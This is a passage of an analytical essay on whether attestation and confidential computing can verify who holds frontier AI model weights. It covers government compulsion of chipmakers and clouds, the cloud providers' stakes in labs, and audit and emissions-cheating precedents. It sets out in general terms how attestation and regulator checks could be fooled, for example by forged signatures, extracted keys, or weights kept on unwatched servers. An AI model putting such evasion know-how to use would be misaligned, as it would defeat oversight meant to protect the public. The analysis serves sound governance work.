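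Apple appears to have complied by openly removing a protection, with no sign that it secretly weakened one. If a cloud operator did the same with confidential computing, its British servers would stop producing attestations, and anyone checking for them would see they were missing. But nobody outside the case knows whether the notice would also have allowed a secret change. Apple argues, among other things, that the Act cannot regulate the security features a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on that point, Britain could have grounds to require cloud operators to keep a way into their customers' confidential virtual machines. The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator is broad enough to cover many cloud providers, but it probably doesn't cover a company that only sells processors.

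### Australia and China

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 is more clearly aimed at manufacturers. It covers companies that make or supply components for communications equipment and companies that write software for it. The authorities can ask such a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. They cannot make it introduce a "systemic weakness" or stop it from fixing one.

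That exception may not protect weight custody. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into equipment connected with a particular person. The government could argue that firmware signed for one server is selective. The Act also forbids help that would put other people's information at risk, which would give a chipmaker a counterargument. Police have mostly used the voluntary requests, and their annual figures up to mid-2024 record no order to build a new capability. Australia's security service does not publish its figures in the same detail.

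China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much vaguer. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with law, and to protect any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. The text neither mentions nor excludes signing keys and firmware. Some legal scholars read Article 7 as a general statement of duty rather than an unlimited power of command. No public case has tested this, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to publish a ruling against the agencies if a company challenged such a request. A checker who relies on chips or data centres from China should therefore assume that the state could obtain any of the four things it might want.

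Governments can also coerce people without a statute. Glaze mentions Google colleagues in Russia whom the authorities had "compelled at gunpoint". A company's signing procedures give little protection if an official threatens the employee who can approve a signature.

### When the company may not talk

National security letters usually come with a ban on disclosure, which the recipient can challenge in court. Australia can imprison someone who reveals an order under its 2018 Act. British officials refused to confirm the notice to Apple for almost two years, and in February 2026 the ICO, Britain's information regulator, upheld one such refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

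A company may even keep an order from its own security staff. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had built software to search its customers' incoming email, complying with a secret demand from a US intelligence agency. Yahoo's security team reportedly found the program in 2015, within weeks of its installation, and thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading.

Forcing a company to lie is different from forbidding it to speak. Glaze says that governments outside authoritarian countries may not compel a company to publish false statements. That limit would be valuable, but it's less certain than Glaze suggests, because Pym never decided whether making Apple sign code would have been compelled speech. A court might also treat a firmware signature as a technical step that makes a machine work, not as a statement.

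Operator endorsements could take advantage of the difference between forcing a provider to stay silent and forcing it to lie. Suppose a cloud provider must sign a new statement every week that a server is in its custody and that nobody has altered its firmware. A secret order can stop the provider from announcing that something has changed, but the provider would have to sign a new lie each week to keep the endorsement valid. It could instead stop signing and let the endorsement expire. A judge might treat that as an indirect disclosure, and providers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, but a regulator would at least know to ask questions. With the five-year endorsements that Intel's software produces by default, the provider could remain silent for years without signing anything false.

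### Shares, licences and location checks

A government may be able to influence a chipmaker without a court order, for example as a shareholder. On 22 August 2025 the United States agreed to buy about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Most of the money came from grants that the government had already promised Intel. But the agreement gave the government no board seat or special access to information, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

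The shares give the US government no formal power over Intel's signing keys. But two weeks before the agreement, President Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Tan kept his job and then made the deal. A chief executive in that position might find it hard to refuse a private request from the government. There is no evidence that anyone has made such a request about attestation.

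Export licences give the government similar leverage over NVIDIA and AMD. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence to export NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In August both companies agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December, Trump said that NVIDIA could sell its more powerful H200 there for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such exports case by case. Each change put billions of dollars at stake for the companies. No public evidence connects these negotiations with a false signature, but a chipmaker that depends on officials' goodwill is less able to refuse them.

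American politicians have also proposed making chips report their location, to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to require this for advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Such checks usually time a chip's signed reply to a message from a known server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

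maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. That might show a regulator which region a chip is in, but not whose building it is in. The check also relies on the chip's secret key, so anyone with a copy of the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was elsewhere. A law requiring manufacturers to install the check would give the government a reason to be involved in what firmware they sign.

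On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking chips, along with unnamed experts who had said that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors allowing remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added in a blog post that the chips had no kill switches either and that neither feature should exist. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

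NVIDIA's denial is plausible, since the discovery of a back door would ruin its business abroad. But the denial concerned chips NVIDIA had already sold, and a government could later order the company to add a back door through a signed update. The regulator's concern about that risk was reasonable even if its specific allegation was wrong, and the risk explains why rival states have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the manufacturer.

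### What one order would get

*Physical integrity* says that a state needs both the chipmaker's keys and the operator's control of the server, and that "Neither alone is sufficient". Whether that is right depends on what the state wants and on whether the lab is cooperating:

| Who gets the order | Taking weights from an unwilling lab | Helping a willing lab deceive a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Usually not enough, because the state also needs the encrypted file | Enough, because the lab can supply everything else |
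| Operator using Intel or AMD chips | Enough if its staff can extract a key or exploit software that nobody measures | Enough if the claim depends on the operator's statement of where the server is |
| Amazon, for its Nitro system | Enough, because Amazon controls both the isolation and the attestation | Enough |
| Custodian of the model key | Not enough without the encrypted file | Enough if the checker relies on the custodian's records |
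| The lab | Enough, with no need to defeat the attestation | Unnecessary |

A government that wanted to steal model weights secretly would do best to compel both the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer could sign altered firmware for the operator to install on the right server. Alternatively, the manufacturer could certify a fake machine as genuine so that it receives the model key, and the operator could supply the encrypted weights. If both companies are American, the US government could issue both orders, so needing two adds legal work but no independent obstacle. A key custodian in another country would add an independent obstacle if it released keys only to named processors and questioned unexpected requests, although the processors' manufacturer would probably still be American.

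A state that wants the weights of a lab in its own territory can order the lab to hand them over. The lab could comply by copying them from a backup, and every attestation from its servers would remain accurate. Attestation therefore protects best against compulsion when the lab is outside the state's reach and the operator is inside it.

### Is compelled disclosure too expensive?

The Apple dispute allows a rough test of Glaze's claim that confidential computing makes compelled disclosure too expensive. At an illustrative $10,000 per engineer per week, the software the FBI wanted would have cost between $120,000 and $400,000. The FBI paid $900,000 for the outside method it used instead, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein. Any state that wants a frontier model can afford such amounts. Forging a report would cost even less if the manufacturer has kept a chip's secret. An operator with a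 server in its own building can extract a key from some Intel processors with about $1,000 of equipment.

So the technical work isn't too difficult, but keeping it secret may be. Before confidential computing, an operator could comply with an order by copying a customer's memory without the customer ever knowing. With attestation, the operator may have to involve a chipmaker, install firmware with an unfamiliar measurement or send someone to tamper with a machine, and each of those steps creates witnesses or evidence. Having independent witnesses co-sign every firmware release would increase the risk of exposure. Glaze acknowledges that a patient government might accept a public release in the hope that nobody would analyse it in time.

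All of this assumes that the customer checks the evidence. A lab that is helping its government deceive a foreign regulator will ignore that evidence, and may be the only party that sees it. Glaze's argument is therefore sound for a tenant who distrusts a cloud provider's government, but it gives a regulator much less assurance about a lab that cooperates with its own government.

The regulator that checks custody reports may also belong to the government that gives the order. An American regulator could be reading reports that are false because of another American agency's order, and the companies might be forbidden to tell it. Officials could prevent this by giving the regulator a legal right to know about any order that affects a custody claim, and by clearing some of its staff to receive that information. A foreign government relying on the regulator's findings would have to trust this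 arrangement.

The state's power also helps the domestic regulator. The state can demand the chipmaker's signing records, question the operator's staff under oath and prosecute anyone who lies. A foreign regulator could do little of this to American companies without the US government's help.

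## What happens when the lab is the cloud's or chipmaker's partner?

A cloud company that a regulator questions under oath may be one of the lab's largest shareholders. Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic, design many of the chips inside them, resell its models and sell competing ones. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% when the lab joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A signature from such a partner is weaker evidence than one from a company with no ties to the lab, but how much weaker depends on which false claim the regulator is worried about.

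### Who owns, supplies and competes with whom

Anthropic's prospectus shows its large financial ties to the cloud companies that host it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that it must pay three of them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic also made 48% of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

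OpenAI has similar ties. All three clouds sell its models, and Microsoft is its most important backer, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Most of the figures below for OpenAI and xAI come from the companies' own announcements. Some of the investments depended on later conditions. Each date is when the tie or figure became public.

| Company | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) |
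|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns 13.7%; minimum payments of $121.3 billion (November 2026) | Resells its models (June 2026) | Invested in SpaceX (2015) |
| Amazon | Owns 14.7%; minimum payments of $110.0 billion (November 2026) | $38 billion cloud contract (November 2025); investment of up to $50 billion (February 2026) | Rival only |
| Microsoft | Investment of up to $5 billion (November 2025); minimum payments of $44.9 billion (November 2026) | Owned about 27%; $250 billion cloud contract (October 2025) | Resells its models (May 2025) |
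| NVIDIA | Investment of up to $10 billion (November 2025); supplies chips | Investment of $30 billion (February 2026); supplies chips | Investor (January 2026); supplies chips |
| AMD | Supplies processors to its hosts | Gave OpenAI the right to earn up to 160 million AMD shares (October 2025); supplies chips | Investor (December 2024) |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with all three labs. The table has no column for Google DeepMind because Google owns it outright, designs its main chips and runs its data centres.

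Two of these ties are unusual. If OpenAI earned all the shares AMD has offered it, it would own about a tenth of AMD, whose root key certifies server processors. Anthropic rents GPUs from a direct competitor. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes an agreement for Anthropic to use GPUs in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, data centres that belong to SpaceX, the owner of xAI.

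A regulator could not draw up this table from one company's filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counts eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named only four of them. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which it has committed about $11.6 billion, and NVIDIA's 2026 filings do not mention Anthropic. Even the size of a stake can be unclear. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with 14.7% unless the cap counts something narrower. None of this implies wrongdoing, since companies write these filings for their own investors, but a regulator would have to demand a full list of ties from the lab.

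### One stake, two incentives

A partner that competes with the lab may want the weights. With a copy of Claude, a rival could study how Anthropic builds models or use the copy to train its own.

A partner that has invested in the lab may want it to pass its custody check. If a regulator exposed a false custody claim, the lab might have to suspend a model, and its shares would probably fall. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the two companies' stakes at over $300 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost them more than $30 billion in total. They would also lose income from renting computing power to the lab and reselling its models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic owes its cloud providers billions while its own customers can leave at any time.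 A lab that lost customers after a failed check might struggle to pay those bills.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to cover for the lab, but also gives its executives a reason not to copy Claude to improve Amazon's own models. Amazon would lose about 15 cents of every dollar that a theft destroyed at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's holding at roughly $74 billion on paper, based on a company filing from April, and at November's offer price the holding is worth more than $150 billion.

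SpaceX is in nearly the opposite position. It owns a competing lab and has no large known stake in Anthropic, so it has more to gain from the weights and less to lose if Anthropic fails a check.

| Host | Reason to steal the weights | Reason to help the lab deceive a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rival with no stake in the lab | Strong | Weak, mainly the rent |
| Rival with a large stake | Weaker | Strong |
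| Investor with no models of its own | Weak | Strong |
| Neither | Weak | Weak, mainly the rent |

A lab worried about theft should therefore prefer a host that owns part of it, but a regulator worried about deception should prefer a host that would benefit if the lab failed. Such a host might falsely accuse the lab, so the regulator would have to inspect before acting on the accusation.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and a founders' company was due to hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes. That limits what they can order Anthropic to do, but they don't need votes to sign a false statement about their own data centres. Google also has influence through funding, because according to Rijo it can tie $30 billion to revenue targets.

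### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's hosts

The fear that a host might steal weights led to an unusually detailed public argument in November 2025, just after Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, responded with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk.

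Habryka argued that a model's weights are at most as safe as the companies that host them. In its policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", and Claude ran in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, the company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine with the weights. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new deployment to a server it had prepared. A competent team could then extract the weights. As evidence, Habryka cited the white paper in which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for safeguards that most data centres lacked.

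Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it probably could not deliver, though he didn't consider its choice of hosts especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including the clouds. (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's name for the safeguards on its more dangerous models.) He would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. Clinton answered that a policy revision on 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern by excluding "sophisticated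 insiders".

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, made the same point at more length. He read "insider" to include people at other companies with authorised access, citing a US government definition. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would agree to it. At this level of capability, he saw the danger as coming from individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought a host's executives added little to it.

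Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) offers some support to both sides on whether a cloud partner's staff count as sophisticated insiders. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights", which could describe a data-centre manager at Amazon. But the definition is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and the policy lists corporate espionage teams separately. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

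Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to systems. This reading narrowed the exception but also weakened his case, because a cloud executive with no authorised access would no longer count as a sophisticated insider, and a theft the executive ordered would look like the corporate espionage Anthropic had promised to resist. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it difficult to get the weights out, but said he was not confident of it.

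Habryka had the better argument about the wording. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) supports him, because it justifies the exclusion by citing the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. He was less convincing on the facts. One reader objected that he had not examined the other safeguards a host might have, and another cited the outside review of Amazon's Nitro system. The TEE.fail attack, published three weeks earlier, made physical extraction more plausible, but nobody in the argument produced evidence about the machines that ran Claude. Clinton may have had such evidence and been unable to share it, a problem attestation is supposed to remedy.

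### What Anthropic has promised since

Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and published two risk reports, each with an appendix on weight security.

| Document | Attackers it says the safeguards should stop | People with access to the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Most attackers, including corporate espionage teams | Excludes sophisticated insiders, in a note on employees |
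| Risk report, February 2026 | Most non-state attackers, including corporate espionage | Excludes sophisticated insiders, without saying whom they work for |
| Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No list | No definition of an insider |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage | Excludes sophisticated insiders |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as places where Claude runs, but does not say whether those companies' executives count as insiders or as corporate spies. It describes ten security controls, including a second employee's approval for access to the weights and network limits that slow the transfer of very large files. These controls are useful against hackers and Anthropic's own staff. None of the ten descriptions explains what would stop a host that tampered with its own servers, although the report redacts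 some details and names physical attacks among the threats it considers.

The August report seems to take the same position. Its appendix, as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, and that the danger is growing as Anthropic adds computing capacity from providers "at uneven security maturity". Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ASL-3 precautions are too weak for an unreleased model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than its best public one.

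Anthropic's version 3.4 also recommends that, at the highest level of capability it discusses, developers defend their weights against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so if Google joined, it could host Claude without counting as a potential thief, despite being a rival. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, since a second careful company with the weights might not add much danger. It is less reassuring to a regulator who wants to know where the weights are.

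Other labs' published policies are vaguer about cloud hosts. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale for different capabilities. xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework aims to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes types of security control. None of the three makes clear whether an executive at a cloud provider counts as an attacker.

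### Who signs for Google's and Amazon's own chips

Futurum Group reports that Anthropic has agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, whose main AI chip is its own Trainium, and five gigawatts of Google's TPUs. When Claude runs on a cloud company's own chips, the company that signs the attestation report could also be the one that owns the data center. If Claude ran only on NVIDIA's chips, a regulator could at least get a report signed by a company that doesn't own the data center.

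Google now uses attestation with TPUs in at least one service, Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models for features in Google's own products, and the user's device checks an attestation before sending any data. The CPUs use AMD's memory encryption and the TPUs use Google's own protections, so AMD can vouch for part of the server, but Google vouches for the part with the TPUs. Google does not appear to offer cloud tenants a report from the TPU itself that a lab could pass on to a regulator.

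Amazon's attestation covers the rented machine rather than the AI chip. Amazon has offered attestation for whole instances since 2025, and it supports instance types with AI chips, but there is apparently no equivalent of the separate report that an NVIDIA GPU produces.

Each chip therefore has only partial attestation, signed by the company that designed it, owns the data centre and holds shares in Anthropic. The other companies that help make the chips don't provide independent attestation either. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs, but it does not sign reports about where they are or what they are running, and it has its own financial interest in Anthropic through the $42 billion of chip notes that Rijo describes.

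### How many organisations would have to lie?

The number of separately owned organisations that would have to lie to make a custody claim false depends on the arrangement. This assumes that a regulator has already reviewed the serving software, and it leaves aside any copies the lab made earlier.

A lab might run its model on NVIDIA GPUs, with Intel processors, in the data centre of a company that has no stake in it. Each of the three companies vouches for something different, so the lab would need only one of them to help it fake the evidence. NVIDIA could sign a false GPU report, Intel could certify a false processor key, or the host could extract a key from one of its servers. The other two companies might still hold records that contradict the false evidence. The host, for instance, knows which servers it installed. Even with an unrelated host, the lab may have financial ties to a chipmaker,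 since NVIDIA has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

If Anthropic ran its model on Trainium chips in an Amazon data centre, two organisations would still have to lie to deceive the regulator, but Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic. Under Nitro, Amazon is the only source of attestations, so no third company signs any of the evidence. If Amazon and Anthropic agreed on a false account, the regulator would have no other company's records to compare it with.

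When Google runs Gemini on TPUs in its own data centre, outsiders have to trust Google alone, because it is the lab, the chip designer, the operator and the signer. AMD might sign a report about an ordinary processor in the same server, but Google could lie about the TPUs without AMD's help.

| Arrangement | Outside companies that sign | Fewest organisations that must lie | Outside companies left to contradict them |
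|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and Intel chips at an unrelated host | NVIDIA, Intel, the host | Two | Two |
| Anthropic on Amazon's chips and premises | Amazon | Two, with shared ownership | None |
| Google's model on Google's chips and premises | None, or AMD for part of the server | One | None, or AMD for part of the server |

Counting Amazon and Anthropic as two fully independent signers would overstate the protection, because a single cause could corrupt both, as with two companies that one government order can reach. A network tap run by an outsider would help in all three arrangements. It would help most with Google, where a false attestation currently doesn't require any outsider to lie.

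### Lessons from auditing

American accounting rules would disqualify most of these signers from auditing the lab. The Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rule bars an accounting firm from auditing a company in which it has any direct financial interest, however small, and generally bars close business relationships between the two. Amazon would fail both tests because it has a direct financial interest in the lab and a close business relationship with it.

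Congress tightened the rules for auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron, and could have lost both fees by objecting to the company's accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made them rotate the partner in charge every five years and created a public board to inspect their work.

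Anthropic has adopted a similar standard for the outsiders who review its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Amazon could not review the report's appendix on weight security under this standard, yet a regulator would have to rely on Amazon's signature for evidence about the same weights.

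Amazon, as a host, is arguably a source of evidence rather than an auditor, much like a company's bank. The bank makes money from the company, yet auditors routinely accept its confirmation of how much is in the account. That confirmation has to come directly from the bank. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 because €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian accounts did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly. When the auditors finally contacted two banks in the Philippines, both said the account documents were false.

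A regulator should likewise get custody evidence directly from the host, since a lab that passes it on can choose what to include. But unlike Wirecard's banks, a host with a large stake in the lab has a reason to protect it, so direct contact solves only part of the problem.

### Lessons from Volkswagen's emissions tests

Habryka thought that a cloud company caught stealing weights would face a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's. The comparison is even better for a lab that deceives a regulator. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and made the cars run cleanly during it. The test measurements were accurate, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides.

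A lab could do much the same by following the rules on its attested servers and keeping readable weights elsewhere. Attestation improves on the old emissions tests because a chip can produce a fresh report at any time, but the lab still knows which servers the regulator is watching.

Bosch, which made Volkswagen's engine control units and much of their software, did not stop the company from cheating on emissions tests. According to German press reports, Bosch warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using the software this way in customers' cars would be illegal, but it kept supplying the parts. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly. Bosch may have known more about how the cheating worked than any regulator did, but it also had a valuable customer to lose.

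The people who exposed the problem had no such relationship. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the limit. American regulators repeated the tests and threatened to withhold approval from new models. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015.

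The European Union then changed how cars are tested and who tests them. Since 2017, new types of car have had to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory. Since 2020, national authorities have had to check cars already on sale, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. For weight custody, the nearest equivalent would be an inspector who arrives unannounced, chooses servers that the AI lab did not offer and looks for readable weights on them.

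### Do contracts, criminal law and staff restrain partners?

Defenders of the present arrangements say that a large company would be foolish to steal from a partner or lie for one. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that such theft would be a felony, that executives would go to prison and that it would hurt Microsoft far more than it helped. American law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and the lab could also sue. No public case shows a cloud company stealing a customer's model.

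Habryka answered with a hypothetical. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude would make this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%. Then:

expected gain = 30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value

break-even loss if caught = 3% ÷ 10% = 30% of the company's value

The theft would be profitable unless exposure cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two trading days, so on these invented numbers a similar scandal would barely deter the theft. The calculation assumes a generously large effect of one model on Microsoft's share price, and it leaves out the risk of prison, which probably matters more to the executive who has to decide. But that risk didn't deter Volkswagen's managers, several of whom were later sentenced to prison.

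Amazon's retail business is a closer precedent for a host that competes with its customers. Amazon had an internal policy against using individual sellers' private data to help its own products compete with theirs. In 2020 its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told Congress he could not guarantee that nobody had ever violated it. The European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon had relied on such data, and in 2022 Amazon accepted a binding ban, monitored by an independent trustee. The case is weak evidence of how often theft of weights would succeed, because a company's staff can reach sellers' data far more easily than encrypted weights, but it suggests that an internal rule needs an outside monitor.

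These restraints are weaker when the partner helps the lab deceive someone else. A contract between Amazon and Anthropic protects each from the other, but neither will sue over a deception they both took part in. Lying to an American federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but a foreign regulator has to rely on its own laws and on getting hold of the people responsible. Anthropic's listing helps somewhat, because shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission could sue if the company misled investors about the security of its weights, wherever the deceived regulator was.

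That leaves employees who might report a false statement. Many people at Volkswagen knew about its emissions-cheating software, yet the company sold cars with it in the United States for years. As far as is publicly known, no employee explained the software to American regulators until the summer of 2015, after road tests had already made the regulators suspicious. A false custody statement could involve far fewer people, so a regulator should not count on one of them coming forward unprompted. Any whistleblower programme should also cover employees of the hosts and chip suppliers, because the engineer who notices a false report may work for Amazon or NVIDIA.
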